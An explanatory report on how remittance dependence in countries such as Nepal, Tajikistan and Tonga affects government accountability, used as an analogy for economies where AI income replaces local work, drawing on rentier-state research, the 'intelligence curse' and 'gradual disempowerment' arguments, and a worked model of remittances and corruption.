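# What remittance-dependent countries show about politics when income no longer comes from local work

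## Money earned abroad and the countries that live on it

Remittances are money that people working abroad send to relatives and friends in their home country. They are small for most countries, with a median of about 2% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. But in Nepal, Tonga and Tajikistan they equal about a third of GDP or more, and losing them would cause a national crisis. This report calls a country remittance-dependent if remittances reach roughly a fifth of its GDP. Researchers disagree about how this dependence affects politics. Some think the money weakens accountability, the degree to which citizens can learn what a government does and punish or reward it. Others think it makes citizens less dependent on their rulers, or that it leads them to withdraw from public life.

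Official remittance statistics count more than the money migrants send home. Our World in Data's *Money sent or brought back by migrants as a share of GDP* (2026) explains that the World Bank's figures add up two items from the International Monetary Fund's accounting manual. The first, personal transfers, covers whatever households in one country give to households in another, in cash or in kind. The second, compensation of employees, covers what seasonal, border and other short-term workers earn in a country where they do not live, plus the pay of residents who work for a foreign entity. A Tajik who settles in Moscow and supports his mother makes a personal transfer. If his cousin goes there for one building season and then returns home, the cousin's pay counts as compensation of employees. Both kinds of migration are common. Marginal Revolution's *Tajikistan fact of the day* (2026) reports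 that roughly 400,000 Tajiks have settled in Russia and hundreds of thousands more go there for short jobs.

### How much, and for whom

Migrants sent $728.6 billion to low- and middle-income countries in 2025, 94% more than in 2016, while the number of migrants from those countries grew by only 28%. These figures come from a report by the UN's International Fund for Agricultural Development, summarized in Global Issues' *Money sent home by migrants nearly doubles in a decade* (2026). The World Bank's *Cutting the cost of sending money home* gives the latest worldwide total, which includes rich countries, as $856 billion in 2024.

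Individual transfers are small. According to IFAD, migrants typically send $300 to $400 nine or ten times a year, which adds up to between $2,700 and $4,000. Dividing the 2025 total by IFAD's estimate of 220 million senders gives about $3,300 each, which is within that range.

A country can receive a large amount in remittances without depending on them. India received $138 billion in 2024, according to the World Bank's *Tracking the changing role of foreign direct investment and remittances*, but its inflow in 2025 was under 4% of GDP. The dependent countries are mostly small or poor. The shares below are World Bank figures republished in Lumistats' *Remittances Received by Country*, except for Nicaragua's, which comes from IFAD.

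| Country | Remittances as a share of GDP, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Tajikistan | 57.7% |
| Tonga | 39.3% |
| Nepal | 32.3% |
| Honduras | 30.1% |
| El Salvador | 27.5% |
| Nicaragua | 27% |
| The Gambia | 23.8% |
| Samoa | 22.4% |

GDP counts what people produce inside the country and does not include remittances. Tajikistan's figure means that for every $100 of goods and services produced at home, almost $58 arrived in remittances.

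### How the money travels and what the statistics miss

*Sending Money Home* (Theodossiadis, Hassanali and Norrlid, 2026), a brief for the Swedish aid agency Sida, lists the main formal channels for remittances as banks, money transfer operators such as Western Union, mobile phone companies and post offices. A transfer firm takes the migrant's money in the host country and has a partner in the home country pay out local currency. It earns a fee and a margin on the exchange rate. Migrants now send more than half of remittances by phone or computer, but relatives still collect many of them in cash at a counter.

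Other remittances never pass through a regulated firm. Migrants carry banknotes home, hand them to a traveling friend, send goods, or use a hawala broker. The broker takes cash in, say, Dubai and phones a partner in the migrant's home town, who pays the family from his own cash. The two brokers settle their debt later. The central bank has no record of the transfer because no bank handled one between the migrant and his family.

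The amount sent through informal channels is uncertain. The UN Capital Development Fund's *Informal Remittance Flow Estimation* (2023) repeats an estimate of 35% to 75% of the recorded flow, but that estimate dates from 2005, before most mobile money existed, and is best read as a sign that the gap is large. Official figures also miss some formal transfers, because certain countries do not record those below a threshold. Because informal transfers go unrecorded, recorded remittances rise when migrants switch from couriers to banks, even if no family is any richer.

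Even the figures for recorded remittances are unreliable. The World Bank's *Tajikistan Shows Strong Economic Momentum but Lags Regional Peers on Digitalizing Trade* (2025) puts remittances to Tajikistan in 2024 at about 49% of GDP, while *EDB reports sharp increase in remittances to Tajikistan*, from the news agency Asia-Plus, gives 45.4% and also credits the World Bank. Tajikistan's own official data are confidential, according to Central Asian Light's *Tajik Migrants Transferred Record Amount of Money Home*. In 2024, the World Bank stopped publishing its regular migration and remittance briefs, the standard reference in the field. Michael Clemens of the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, sees the information getting worse as remittances grow more important (Clemens (2026), in *The Geography of Remittances*). These problems don't cast doubt on whether Tajikistan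 or Tonga is dependent on remittances, but they make small year-to-year changes and small differences between countries poor evidence.

### From a wage in Qatar to a shop in Nepal

Bibha lives with her family in southeastern Nepal. Her husband works in Qatar and sends money every month, and the whole household is in trouble when a payment doesn't arrive, according to Africanews' *Migrant workers sent US$685 billion in remittances to families in 2024* (2025). Money like this goes through four stages between the worker's wage and a shop near the family's home, and at each stage a different government, or none, can take a share.

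Nepal's government cannot have tax withheld from the wages of a Nepali migrant in Qatar, because the employer is outside its jurisdiction. Qatar does not tax wages, though Russia, where most Tajik migrants work, does.

The worker then sends the money home. At the average prices IFAD reports, sending $350 costs about $16 through a digital service and about $26 through a non-digital one. The host government can also tax the transfer. The United States introduced a 1% tax on cash remittances in mid-2025, according to Nearshore Americas. In Nepal, the firm that pays out the money earns a fee, and the government can tax the firm's profit.

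Remittances belong to the households that receive them. In The Kathmandu Post's *Nepal’s remittance boom is hiding a hiring bust* (2026), Swaran Singh and Shree Prasad Devkota write that families in Nepal spend the money on schooling, medical care, debts and housing. They call this a privately financed system of household welfare. Worldwide, about three quarters of remittances go to immediate needs such as food and shelter.

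The home government has its best chance to collect revenue from remittances at the last stage, when the family spends them. If the family buys imported rice or an imported phone, the state collects duty at the border and can collect sales tax at the till. If the family buys vegetables from a neighbor, the state probably collects nothing. Asia-Plus names the same two sources of revenue for Tajikistan, the transfer firms and the sellers of goods and services. When a Tajik migrant brings his season's pay home in cash, he skips the transfer firm, so the state can collect revenue only from the sellers. Tajikistan's government collected $6.83 billion between January and October 2026. The Times of Central Asia (2026), in *Tajikistan’s Budget Revenues Reach 95.7% of Annual Target in Ten Months*, links this result to growing imports, money from migrants and changes in the tax system.

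This income is still a hard-earned wage, but it is largely separate from local labor. No Nepali employer hired Bibha's husband or pays him. A strike in Kathmandu would not interrupt his wage, and a recession there would not cut it. The Nepali state does not need his work to keep its own factories and offices running, and his household can eat without anyone in it holding a local job. The separation is not complete, because he remains a citizen with family in Nepal, may come back, and decides each month how much to send.

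### Who gets the money first

Oil revenue, foreign aid and foreign investment also bring outside money into poor countries. They differ politically from remittances largely because of who receives the money first.

Oil income usually reaches the state first, because governments own most of the world's underground reserves and collect royalties and the profits of national oil companies. A state that lives mainly on such income, and little on taxing its citizens' work, is called a rentier state. Aid often takes a similar path. *Migrant remittances* (Salcedo, 2025) reports a talk in which the political scientist Joseph Wright said that aid goes to governments, to firms they control or to firms close to them, whereas remittances mostly "flow to families outside of government control". Some aid goes to charities and local groups instead, so the contrast with remittances is weaker for aid than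 for oil. Foreign investment reaches a company first, but the government can influence it through permits, land and tax terms, which it can grant to friends and refuse to others.

A ruler who controls oil money can spend it on patronage, meaning jobs, money or favors for chosen people in return for political support. He cannot do this with remittances like Bibha's, because they go directly to households. Theodossiadis and colleagues make the same point from the standpoint of an aid agency, arguing that donors and governments cannot direct remittances, since migrants choose whom to pay and families choose what to buy. In both 2023 and 2024, remittances to developing countries exceeded foreign investment and aid combined, according to UN DESA (2025), the UN's economic and social affairs department.

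A government that cannot take remittances directly may still collect a good part of them through customs and sales taxes when recipients spend the money. Remittances are also unevenly distributed, so any independence they give people from their rulers is uneven too. Using a 2019–20 household survey from the Marshall Islands, Tjernstrom (2026) found in *Who gets Pacific remittances and state assistance, and how much?* that remittances reached 43% of people in the poorest fifth of the population, while state assistance reached 25%. Yet that fifth received only 10% of all remittance money, compared with 40% of the assistance.

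Remittance-dependent countries are among the few places where a large part of the population has lived for years on money that did not come from local work. Artificial intelligence could separate income from local work in a similar way. If AI systems took over most paid work, households might come to live on AI income, meaning income produced by AI systems and their owners' capital instead of by human work, and governments might need their citizens' labor much less. This has not yet happened in any country. The comparison is only partial, because a person still earns a remittance, and it goes to families first, which AI income may never do. Still, evidence from these countries can address four questions. Do governments stay accountable to people whose local work they do not need? How do they raise taxes when they cannot tax the wages that households live on? What happens to politics when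 skilled citizens emigrate? And do households with outside income keep voting, protesting and taking part in public life?

### Exit, voice and the problem of cause

Much of this research uses terms from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. People who are unhappy with a firm or a government can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). For a citizen, exit means emigrating, and voice means voting, petitioning or marching. Exit can weaken voice, since emigrants no longer join demonstrations at home and may have been the people most likely to organize them. But emigrants also send remittances to people who stay, who may use the money to pay for political action or to get by without it.

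Emigration also makes the evidence hard to interpret. If a researcher finds that countries with more remittances have worse governments, the money may have made the governments worse. Bad government may instead have driven people abroad, who then sent money home. Or a war may have both damaged the government and scattered the population. A simple comparison of countries would look the same in all three cases.

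The bias can also favor the opposite conclusion. Wright and his co-authors report a strong correlation between remittances and transitions away from dictatorship. But migrants tend to send more when their families are in difficulty, and the crisis behind that difficulty may also lead people to protest. Remittances and protest would then rise together even if neither caused the other, which is why they do not rely on the correlation alone. Comparing neighbors within one country only partly solves the problem, because families that send someone abroad may already have been richer, bolder or angrier with the government.

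One remedy is an instrumental variable: an outside factor that shifts remittances but should affect politics in no other way. Take two similar districts in Nepal, one with many workers in the Gulf and the other with many in India. A construction boom raises Gulf wages. The first district now receives more money, for a reason that has nothing to do with its own politicians. The researcher measures how much more money it received than the second district, measures how differently its politics moved, and divides the second number by the first:

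effect of remittances = (change in politics due to the boom) ÷ (change in remittances due to the boom)

In a made-up example, if the boom brought the Gulf district an extra $100 per person and voter turnout there fell by 2 percentage points relative to the other district, the estimate would be that turnout falls by 2 points for each extra $100 per person.

The calculation is valid only if the boom changes remittances noticeably and affects politics through remittances alone. The researcher can check the first condition, but no statistical test can fully establish the second, which may well fail in this example. Higher Gulf wages would also draw more young men out of the district, and turnout could fall because they were absent on election day, whatever their families did with the money. A researcher can try to measure that departure separately, or look for an instrument that raises the pay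 of migrants already abroad without encouraging others to leave. Even a valid instrument shows only the effect of the remittances it changes. An estimate based on Gulf construction wages describes families with a worker in the Gulf, and it may be a poor guide to a Tongan household whose relatives settled overseas a generation ago.

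## The argument that governments neglect people whose work they do not need

Most governments need their citizens to work. Taxes on wages supply much of their revenue, and citizens staff their offices and armies. Some writers on AI think this need is a large part of why governments provide schools, courts and elections, and that they would provide less of each if machines did the work. Drago and Laine (2025) make this argument most directly in *The Intelligence Curse*.

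### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine expect large firms to automate office jobs from the bottom up. In their example, an AI system does a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. At first the firm hires fewer juniors but fires nobody. Layoffs come later, perhaps in a recession, and spread to managers and possibly executives as the systems improve. A firm that keeps its staff out of loyalty loses business to competitors that replace theirs. Robots eventually automate manual work too.

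Income then moves from workers to the owners of AI systems, data centers, land and energy, and the source of government revenue shifts with it. In 2022 corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine treat it as a sign that the curse is taking hold when an ordinary country's revenue starts to look like a resource exporter's.

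Once a government's revenue comes from AI, it no longer gets a financial return from spending on people. Governments now recover some of the cost of a school because educated workers earn more and pay more tax. If AI does the work, the treasury gets a better return from a power plant that supplies a data center. Parents may still want human teachers, but the government no longer has a financial reason to employ them. Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive, in companies as well as states, the intelligence curse.

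People also lose bargaining power. Drago and Laine think powerful organizations look after ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in money, and they can threaten a ruler's power by voting or revolting. AI would remove the first reason, and it would weaken the second if a government could detect unrest early and put it down with autonomous weapons. If everyone received a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government, they would have little power to make the government keep paying it. A country that taxed its AI companies to pay for it might also fall behind countries that did not.

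That last point is important to the argument because it explains why well-meaning governments might behave like bad ones. Drago and Laine borrow a historical example from a 2024 article by McInnes and colleagues, *Anarchy as Architect*. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small chariot-riding elite could dominate the battlefield, and power became concentrated. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole infantries, so power spread out again. On this view, states do not freely choose how to treat their people, because rivals defeat those that choose an uncompetitive arrangement.

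The argument's first step can be challenged. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in all twelve industrialized economies it examined, labor's share of income is above the level that would maximize wages. Technology that lowered the share could therefore raise pay, and workers would still be worth taxing. But once the share fell below that level, further declines would cut wages. Drago and Laine worry about an economy in which firms no longer want most workers at any wage those workers could live on.

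### Soldiers, clerks and taxpayers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument beyond money. It distinguishes two ways people keep institutions working for them. One is deliberate, such as voting. The other requires no intention, because a state cannot function without human labor and thought and so has to keep enough people healthy, educated and willing to cooperate.

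Following the historian Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that states became more responsive because they depended on citizens for labor, taxes and military service. A state that needed skilled workers had reason to build schools, and one that needed a motivated army had reason to extend political rights. They think the same pressures helped turn South Korea and Taiwan from autocracies into democracies.

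The argument also covers governments' need for soldiers and police, which tax records don't measure. A government that mistreats the population its soldiers come from risks a coup, or soldiers who stand aside while others overthrow it. Individual soldiers can also refuse orders. Automated forces would remove both restraints. In the courts and ministries, AI systems that draft and interpret laws could make government too complicated for citizens to understand or challenge.

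This can happen without anyone planning it, as ministries adopt AI to save money and armies adopt it because their rivals have. Kulveit and colleagues call the result gradual disempowerment and write that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. Their account also implies that a government could stop taxing wages and still need its citizens as soldiers and clerks, which is roughly the position of a remittance-dependent state today.

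### Where the idea of the rentier state comes from

Both works use the rentier state as their precedent. Hussein Mahdavy gave the term its current meaning in a 1970 study of Iran, which defined a rentier state as one that receives substantial rents from foreign individuals, companies or governments. A rent here is income well above the cost of producing whatever is sold. In 1987 Hazem Beblawi narrowed the definition to states that receive the rent directly from foreigners and where only a few people help to generate it, while the majority only distribute or use it. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, notes that this definition excludes remittances.

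Ross sorts the proposed links between oil and autocracy into three kinds. The first, the rentier effect, works through the government's budget. A state with oil money can tax lightly, and people who pay little tax may demand less of a say. This reverses the tax bargain, in which a government that needs its citizens' taxes grants them services or a say in return. The state can also spend more on patronage and use its money to keep independent business and civic groups from forming. Kaire (2026), in *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, warns that the AI boom could have a similar effect by creating business elites who defer to the ruler.

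In the repression effect, governments use oil revenue to pay for police and soldiers. The modernization effect works through changes in society rather than through the state. Economic growth usually brings more education and more specialized jobs, which make people better at organizing and harder to replace. Growth from oil can raise incomes without bringing either change.

Terry Lynn Karl's *The Paradox of Plenty* (1997), a study of oil states, adds that the way a country earns its living changes its institutions, which in turn encourage or discourage productive activity. A state could therefore remain badly run after the original incentive had weakened.

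Not every specialist accepts the taxation argument. Ross quotes John Waterbury, who found little evidence that taxes in the Middle East had led people to demand that governments explain how they spent the money. Heavy taxation had produced revolts there, but not pressure for democracy.

To test whether oil hinders democracy, Ross used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He related each country's score on a 0–10 democracy scale to its oil exports five years earlier, allowing for income, religion, membership of the OECD and its previous score. Each additional percentage point of GDP in oil exports went with a score about 0.035 points lower. For Kuwait, whose fuel exports equaled 46% of GDP, that comes to:

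46 × 0.0346 ≈ 1.6 points

Other minerals had an effect of similar size, so this was not a peculiarity of oil.

### Whether oil really causes autocracy

Ross reports in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he used fixed effects, a method that in practice compares each country with its own past. The countries with oil may have been autocratic for other reasons.

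Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, examined this possibility using data going back to 1800. They compared countries with their own past and found no general tendency for resource wealth to cause autocracy. They judged that 45 of 53 resource-reliant states had benefited or been unaffected, and that only eight might have suffered. The curse also has regional exceptions. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports Thad Dunning's finding that oil-rich countries in Latin America were on average more democratic than their peers, and that dictatorships there were more likely to democratize if they had oil.

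Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and concluded that Haber and Menaldo were right about most of history but wrong about recent decades. No country produced even $100 of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949, so most of the 200 years of data provide almost no evidence about oil's political effects. Until the late 1960s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profit from developing countries' oil. Governments took over that profit in the 1970s by nationalizing the industry or renegotiating contracts. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without oil did so at more than twice the rate of those with it.

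Andersen and Ross also object to judging oil states by their own progress alone. Many became somewhat more democratic, but countries without oil democratized much more over the same years.

Their reply is persuasive, and it matters here beyond the case of oil. Oil took few workers to produce both before and after nationalization. Nationalization changed who received the profit, and the political damage appeared only once governments did. This is good evidence that the recipient matters, but it isn't conclusive, because oil prices also jumped in the 1970s, so governments gained much more money as well as control of it.

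The evidence is also mostly about dictatorships. Ross concluded in a later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable. This does not imply that new revenue will turn an established democracy into a dictatorship, and most of the countries where AI could soon replace workers on a large scale are either democracies or China.

### Norway, Oman and the vote

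Norway is the usual counterexample. It has a sovereign wealth fund worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per citizen, and it remains a democracy. Drago and Laine accept the example but think few countries can copy Norway. When it found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had a capable civil service, little corruption and an active press. They cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. A reader discussing *The Intelligence Curse* on the forum LessWrong objected that Norway and Congo, which the essays contrast, differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove that institutions made the difference.

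The Norwegian case is also limited because the state still needs its people. Around 70% of the government's revenue still comes from sources other than oil, and Norwegians still run the country's hospitals, firms and army. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can receive a large rent without neglecting its people, but not what happens when the state stops needing them.

Autocracies vary too. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, one of the fastest declines in the world, while Equatorial Guinea, with similar resource income per person, remained desperately poor. Oman is therefore a poor example of a rentier state where most citizens live in abject poverty, though *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which sides with Drago and Laine, lists it as one. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, the political scientists whom Drago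 and Laine cite for the comparison with Equatorial Guinea, attribute generosity like Oman's to rulers' fear of revolt. Drago and Laine answer that a ruler can withdraw what he gave out of fear, and that AI surveillance would give him less to fear.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) relies on the idea that people threatened by automation in a democracy can vote for redistribution, and argues that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues don't dispute that elections would continue, but they expect politicians to rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them, until voters choose the people in office but have little influence on what the state does. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a different reason. It argues that each time an institution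 bypasses human judgment, people lose some of the expertise and standing they would need to contest the next decision.

These accounts describe what could happen, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter standard. Dependence on AI doesn't by itself mean disempowerment, because people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules. Disempowerment is permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. That objection casts doubt on whether governments will ever stop needing people's work, but it doesn't address how they would behave if they did.

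The central disagreement is about why governments obey elections. If courts, habits and parties are enough to make them obey, voters can lose their economic role and still tax the owners of AI. If governments obey partly because citizens could otherwise strike, stop paying taxes or refuse to serve, the vote loses power as those threats weaken. The token tax paper concludes from the second view that legislatures should tax AI before they lose the incentive to do it.

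### What remittance-dependent countries can test

Evidence from oil states cannot settle whether governments neglect people whose work they do not need. These states usually get their money from a source other than their citizens and also need few citizens to produce it, so either could explain bad government. Remittances make it possible to separate the two explanations, at least roughly.

| | State's revenue relies heavily on local work | State's revenue relies less on local work |
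|---|---|---|
| Outside income is small or reaches households first | Most industrial economies | Remittance-dependent countries |
| Large outside income reaches the state first | Norway | Kuwait |

If the harm comes from the source of state revenue, income paid straight to households should cause much less of it. Such income does not directly give the ruler money for patronage or police, and families who can pay their own bills have less need of his favors. Some harm could remain, because the state collects customs and sales taxes when families spend, and some researchers expect that easy revenue to increase corruption.

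If the harm comes instead from citizens' loss of economic importance, it should also appear in Nepal and Tajikistan, even though families there hold the money. Governments would be expected to let schools and clinics decline and do little to create jobs, because local workers contribute less of the country's income. Ross's modernization effect also predicts harm, because remittances can raise incomes without creating specialized jobs at home. However, Nepali families spend part of the money on schooling, which complicates that prediction.

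Governments of remittance-dependent countries still need their people in some ways. Migrants remain citizens, and a government that relies on taxing what their families buy has some interest in how much they earn, so it may even gain by training nurses to work abroad. It also still recruits its soldiers and officials at home. If accountability suffers anyway, and emigration itself is not the cause, that is a bad sign for an economy in which AI does both the earning and the soldiering. If accountability holds up, that is less reassuring than it looks, because the explanation may be these needs, which an AI-powered state would not have.

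*The price of wealth* (Chaudhry 1989) compares Saudi Arabia, where the state controlled the oil money, with the Yemen Arab Republic, where private citizens controlled the remittances, through a boom from 1973 to 1983 and the recession after it. The institutions that collected taxes declined in both countries during the boom, so the decline did not require the state to control the money. But who controlled it did affect the government's relations with business. When the recession came, Saudi merchants whom the state had sponsored blocked its attempts to cut their subsidies and raise revenue. Yemen's merchants had grown rich on private income, independently of the state, but they could not stop the government from imposing a thorough austerity program on them.

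## The case that remittances weaken government accountability

Some economists think that remittances, such as Yemen's, can make a government govern worse even though it never handles the money. A family with a son abroad can pay a private doctor when the public clinic runs out of medicine. The family then has less reason to complain, so officials can divert part of the clinic's budget to themselves or their supporters. This is called the substitution effect, in which a government cuts public services because households can now buy them privately.

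Abdih, Chami and colleagues (2008), in *Remittances and Institutions*, turned the idea into a mathematical model and made what they believe was the first attempt to measure it. They had in mind a 2003 proposal by Xavier Sala-i-Martin and Arvind Subramanian, who used Nigeria as an example to argue that a state could reduce the political damage from oil by distributing the revenue to its people. Remittances already go directly to households. If remittances also corrupt governments, then paying oil revenue to households instead of the state would not be enough to prevent the damage.

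### How the model works

The model has one household, which stands for the whole population, and one government. The household earns y at home and pays a share t of it in tax. It also receives R in remittances and pays no tax on them. It spends some of its money on private goods, c, such as food and clothes, and some on services, g, such as schooling, health care or security. The government can supply the same services, in an amount G, and the household values a dollar of public schooling exactly as much as a dollar of private schooling. Its satisfaction is

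α log c + (1 − α) log(g + G)

where α, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to private goods. The logarithms mean that each extra dollar adds less satisfaction than the one before.

The government collects ty in tax. It spends part of this on services and keeps the rest, s, for its own purposes, which Abdih and colleagues call corruption. It cares about both s and the household, and it tries to maximize

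β log s + (1 − β) × (the household's satisfaction)

The number β measures the government's self-interest, from 0 if it cares only about the household to 1 if it cares only about itself.

The government sets the local school's budget first, and each family then decides whether to hire a tutor. Millions of families cannot bargain with a ministry as one body, so each takes the state of the school as given. The government can predict how they will all respond to a budget cut, and it takes that into account when setting the budget. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. If all families refused to buy private services, they might force the government to spend more, but Abdih and colleagues consider that unrealistic.

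The solution is simpler than the setup suggests. Once the household has responded, its satisfaction depends only on the total of its after-tax income, its remittances and the public services it gets. The government is therefore dividing the country's whole income, y + R, between itself and the household, and its best choice is to keep exactly the share β:

s = β(y + R)

The rest of the tax revenue pays for services:

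G = ty − β(y + R) = (t − β)y − βR

Although the government cannot tax remittances, it gains from them. For each dollar that arrives, it cuts spending on services by β dollars and keeps the savings, and the household uses its own money to replace part of what was cut. The government gains as much as if it taxed remittances at the rate β.

### Remittances added to local income, and remittances that replace it

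Suppose local income is 100, the tax rate is 0.3 and β is 0.1. Without remittances, the government collects 30, keeps 10 and provides services worth 20. If the household also receives 30 in remittances, the government still collects 30, but it now keeps 13 and provides services worth only 17. The household is still better off, because its total consumption, including public services, rises from 90 to 117. It would have risen to 120 if the government had not kept the extra 3.

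Abdih and colleagues hold local income fixed when they raise remittances (R). A case in which outside income replaces local income is more useful for a comparison with AI, and the following calculation of it is this report's own. If local income (y) falls to 70 while R rises to 30, total income is still 100. The government again keeps 10, but services fall to 11.

| | Local income only | Remittances added | Remittances replace local income | Replacement, with remittances taxed at 30% |
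|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local income (y) | 100 | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Remittances (R) | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Tax revenue | 30 | 30 | 21 | 30 |
| Kept by the government (s) | 10 | 13 | 10 | 10 |
| Public services (G) | 20 | 17 | 11 | 20 |
| Services the household buys (g), if α = 0.7 | 7 | 18.1 | 16 | 7 |
| Household's total consumption | 90 | 117 | 90 | 90 |

Services fall much further in the replacement case, though the government steals no more than before. The whole drop of 9 is lost tax revenue, from the 30% tax on the 30 of income that moved out of the tax base. Taxing R like y restores the original result, as the last column shows.

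In practice, remittances are partly taxed through customs and sales taxes. In a later version of the paper, Abdih, Chami and colleagues (2010) describe this as a second way for remittances to encourage corruption, because a larger base for other taxes makes it easier for officials to take public money. The equations omit this effect, and adding it changes one of their predictions. If the state captures more than the share β of each remitted dollar, remittances increase services as well as corruption. With a capture rate of 15%, the government in the example would keep 13, as before, but would provide 21.5 in services instead of 17.

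The model's main difference from the intelligence curse is that it also keeps β constant. Drago and Laine expect governments to care less about people whose work they do not need, which here means a higher β. If β rose to 0.15 in the replacement case, the government would keep 15 and provide services worth 6. Taxing the outside income would raise services to 15, still short of the original 20, because a tax replaces lost revenue but does not restore people's bargaining power.

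### What the model omits

The equations give citizens no way to remove the government. Elections and revolts enter only through the background assumptions that a government must care somewhat about households to stay in power, and that one greedy enough for β to exceed t would soon lose office. The model therefore can't show whether remittances make it easier or harder to punish a corrupt official. A family that no longer needs a local boss's favors may be more willing to vote against him, which would lower β.

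Another problem is that the model has only a single household, while many real families, including most of the poorest in the Marshall Islands, receive no remittances. When the public clinic deteriorates, a family without a migrant loses the service and has no new money to pay for a replacement. Everyone in the model gains from remittances despite the corruption, but if it included families without migrants, they could end up worse off than if no remittances had come.

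The substitution effect also requires a service that people can buy. Abdih and colleagues acknowledge that if no private substitute exists, untaxed remittances do not change what the government does. Private money can replace a school or a clinic fairly easily, and sometimes a road, but replacing a court is much harder. Abdih and colleagues cite the hometown associations of Mexican emigrants, which pool money to build schools, clinics and roads, and often outspend the public works budget. They also assume in their model that migrants send the same amount however corrupt the government is. When they changed the model to let migrants choose how much to send, the migrants sent less to countries where officials would take more, which would limit the damage.

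### The evidence from coastlines

To test the prediction, Abdih and colleagues compared 111 countries' average ratios of remittances to GDP in the 1990s with their World Bank scores for control of corruption in 2000. Most scores lie between −2.5 and 2.5, and a higher score means less corruption. After controlling for income, energy extraction, ethnic divisions and either religion or the origin of the legal system, they found that each extra percentage point of remittances relative to GDP was associated with a score 0.02 to 0.03 points lower.

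Since corruption may also drive people abroad, the study used an instrumental variable, the share of a country's land within 100 kilometers of the sea. Countries with more land near the sea tend to have more emigrants and receive more remittances. With this instrument, the estimated effect grew to between 0.12 and 0.13 points for each percentage point of GDP received in remittances. Taken literally, additional remittances worth 10% of GDP would lower a country's score by about a quarter of the usual range.

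Abdih and colleagues blame poor data for the gap between the two estimates. Random errors in measuring remittances make their effect look smaller than it is, and a good instrument corrects for this. But they calculate that errors would have to account for 78% of the variation in recorded remittances to explain the whole gap. That isn't absurd, since so much money is sent informally, and they cite another study that implies 85%. Alternatively, coastlines may affect corruption in ways unrelated to remittances.

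Coastal countries are on average richer and more urban, trade slightly more and have lower infant mortality. Abdih and colleagues reply that these advantages usually go with better government, so they should lead the estimates to understate any harm from remittances. When they controlled for trade, population characteristics and continent, the estimates stayed between 0.11 and 0.13. This is a good answer, but it does not deal with emigration, which they name as the reason coastlines predict remittances. Emigration takes away voters, officials and organizers as well as bringing in remittances, so the instrument cannot separate the effect of the money from the effect of their absence. In 2008 they said they lacked the data to separate the two. They argued that emigration probably helps institutions, because the chance to leave encourages people to study, but that assumes an answer to the question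 in doubt.

The instrument is also rather weak. The F-statistic, which measures how well an instrument predicts remittances, was 7.6 in one version and 9.95 in the other, and researchers usually want at least 10. The effect was still significant in a test designed for weak instruments. A second instrument, the distance to the nearest large source of remittances, gave a similar estimate in three of four versions. In the fourth, the effect was half as large and not statistically significant.

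Abdih and colleagues also looked at other World Bank scores. Remittances lowered the scores for government effectiveness and the rule of law by about as much as the score for control of corruption. The substitution effect doesn't explain the rule of law result well, since that score covers courts and contract enforcement, which families can hardly buy for themselves. Remittances had no detectable effect on the score for "voice and accountability", which covers political, civil and human rights. The study is evidence that officials in remittance-receiving countries steal more, but it does not show that citizens lose their formal means of holding them to account.

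### The evidence from the price of oil

In *The Perils of Unearned Foreign Income*, the political scientist Faisal Ahmed (2012) studied 97 countries from 1975 to 2004 and found that foreign aid and remittances made governments less likely to fall in more autocratic countries. He argues that aid gives a ruler money directly, while remittances let the ruler spend less on public services and more on patronage. The argument about remittances is the substitution effect again, and Ahmed stated in a 2014 correction that the article should have cited Abdih and colleagues.

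Ahmed (2017), in *The Political Economy of Unearned Foreign Income*, estimates that an extra percentage point of GDP in aid and remittances combined cut a government's chance of losing office in a given year by about 5 percentage points. To separate cause from correlation, Ahmed used the fact that when oil is expensive, the Persian Gulf states send more aid to poor Muslim countries and employ more of their workers. But when he later tested this instrument on remittances alone between 1984 and 2004, it predicted them poorly, with an F-statistic of 1.2. The earlier study also covers the 1970s, when remittances surged, but much of the effect it found may still come from aid. *Remittances and democratization* (2015) even found that remittances help to end some dictatorships.

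Ahmed (2013), in *Remittances Deteriorate Governance*, studied remittances separately and used a more elaborate instrument, the oil price combined with a Muslim country's distance from Mecca. Labor migration to the Gulf had grown rapidly after the 1973 oil crisis. The number of Pakistani workers there rose from roughly 500,000 in 1975 to over 1.25 million in 1979. Countries close to the Gulf received the most money relative to their size. Jordan's remittances averaged 17.7% of GDP, compared with 3% in Bangladesh.

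His data covered 57 poor countries without oil from 1984 to 2004. A commercial risk-rating service had scored their corruption on a 6-point scale, with particular attention to patronage, nepotism and secret party funding. A one-standard-deviation increase in remittances, about 5.6% of GDP, raised corruption by 1.5 points, roughly the difference between Costa Rica and Niger. The effect was larger in more autocratic countries, and Ahmed (2022), in *Research Narrative*, says the harm occurs mainly in countries with weak, undemocratic institutions.

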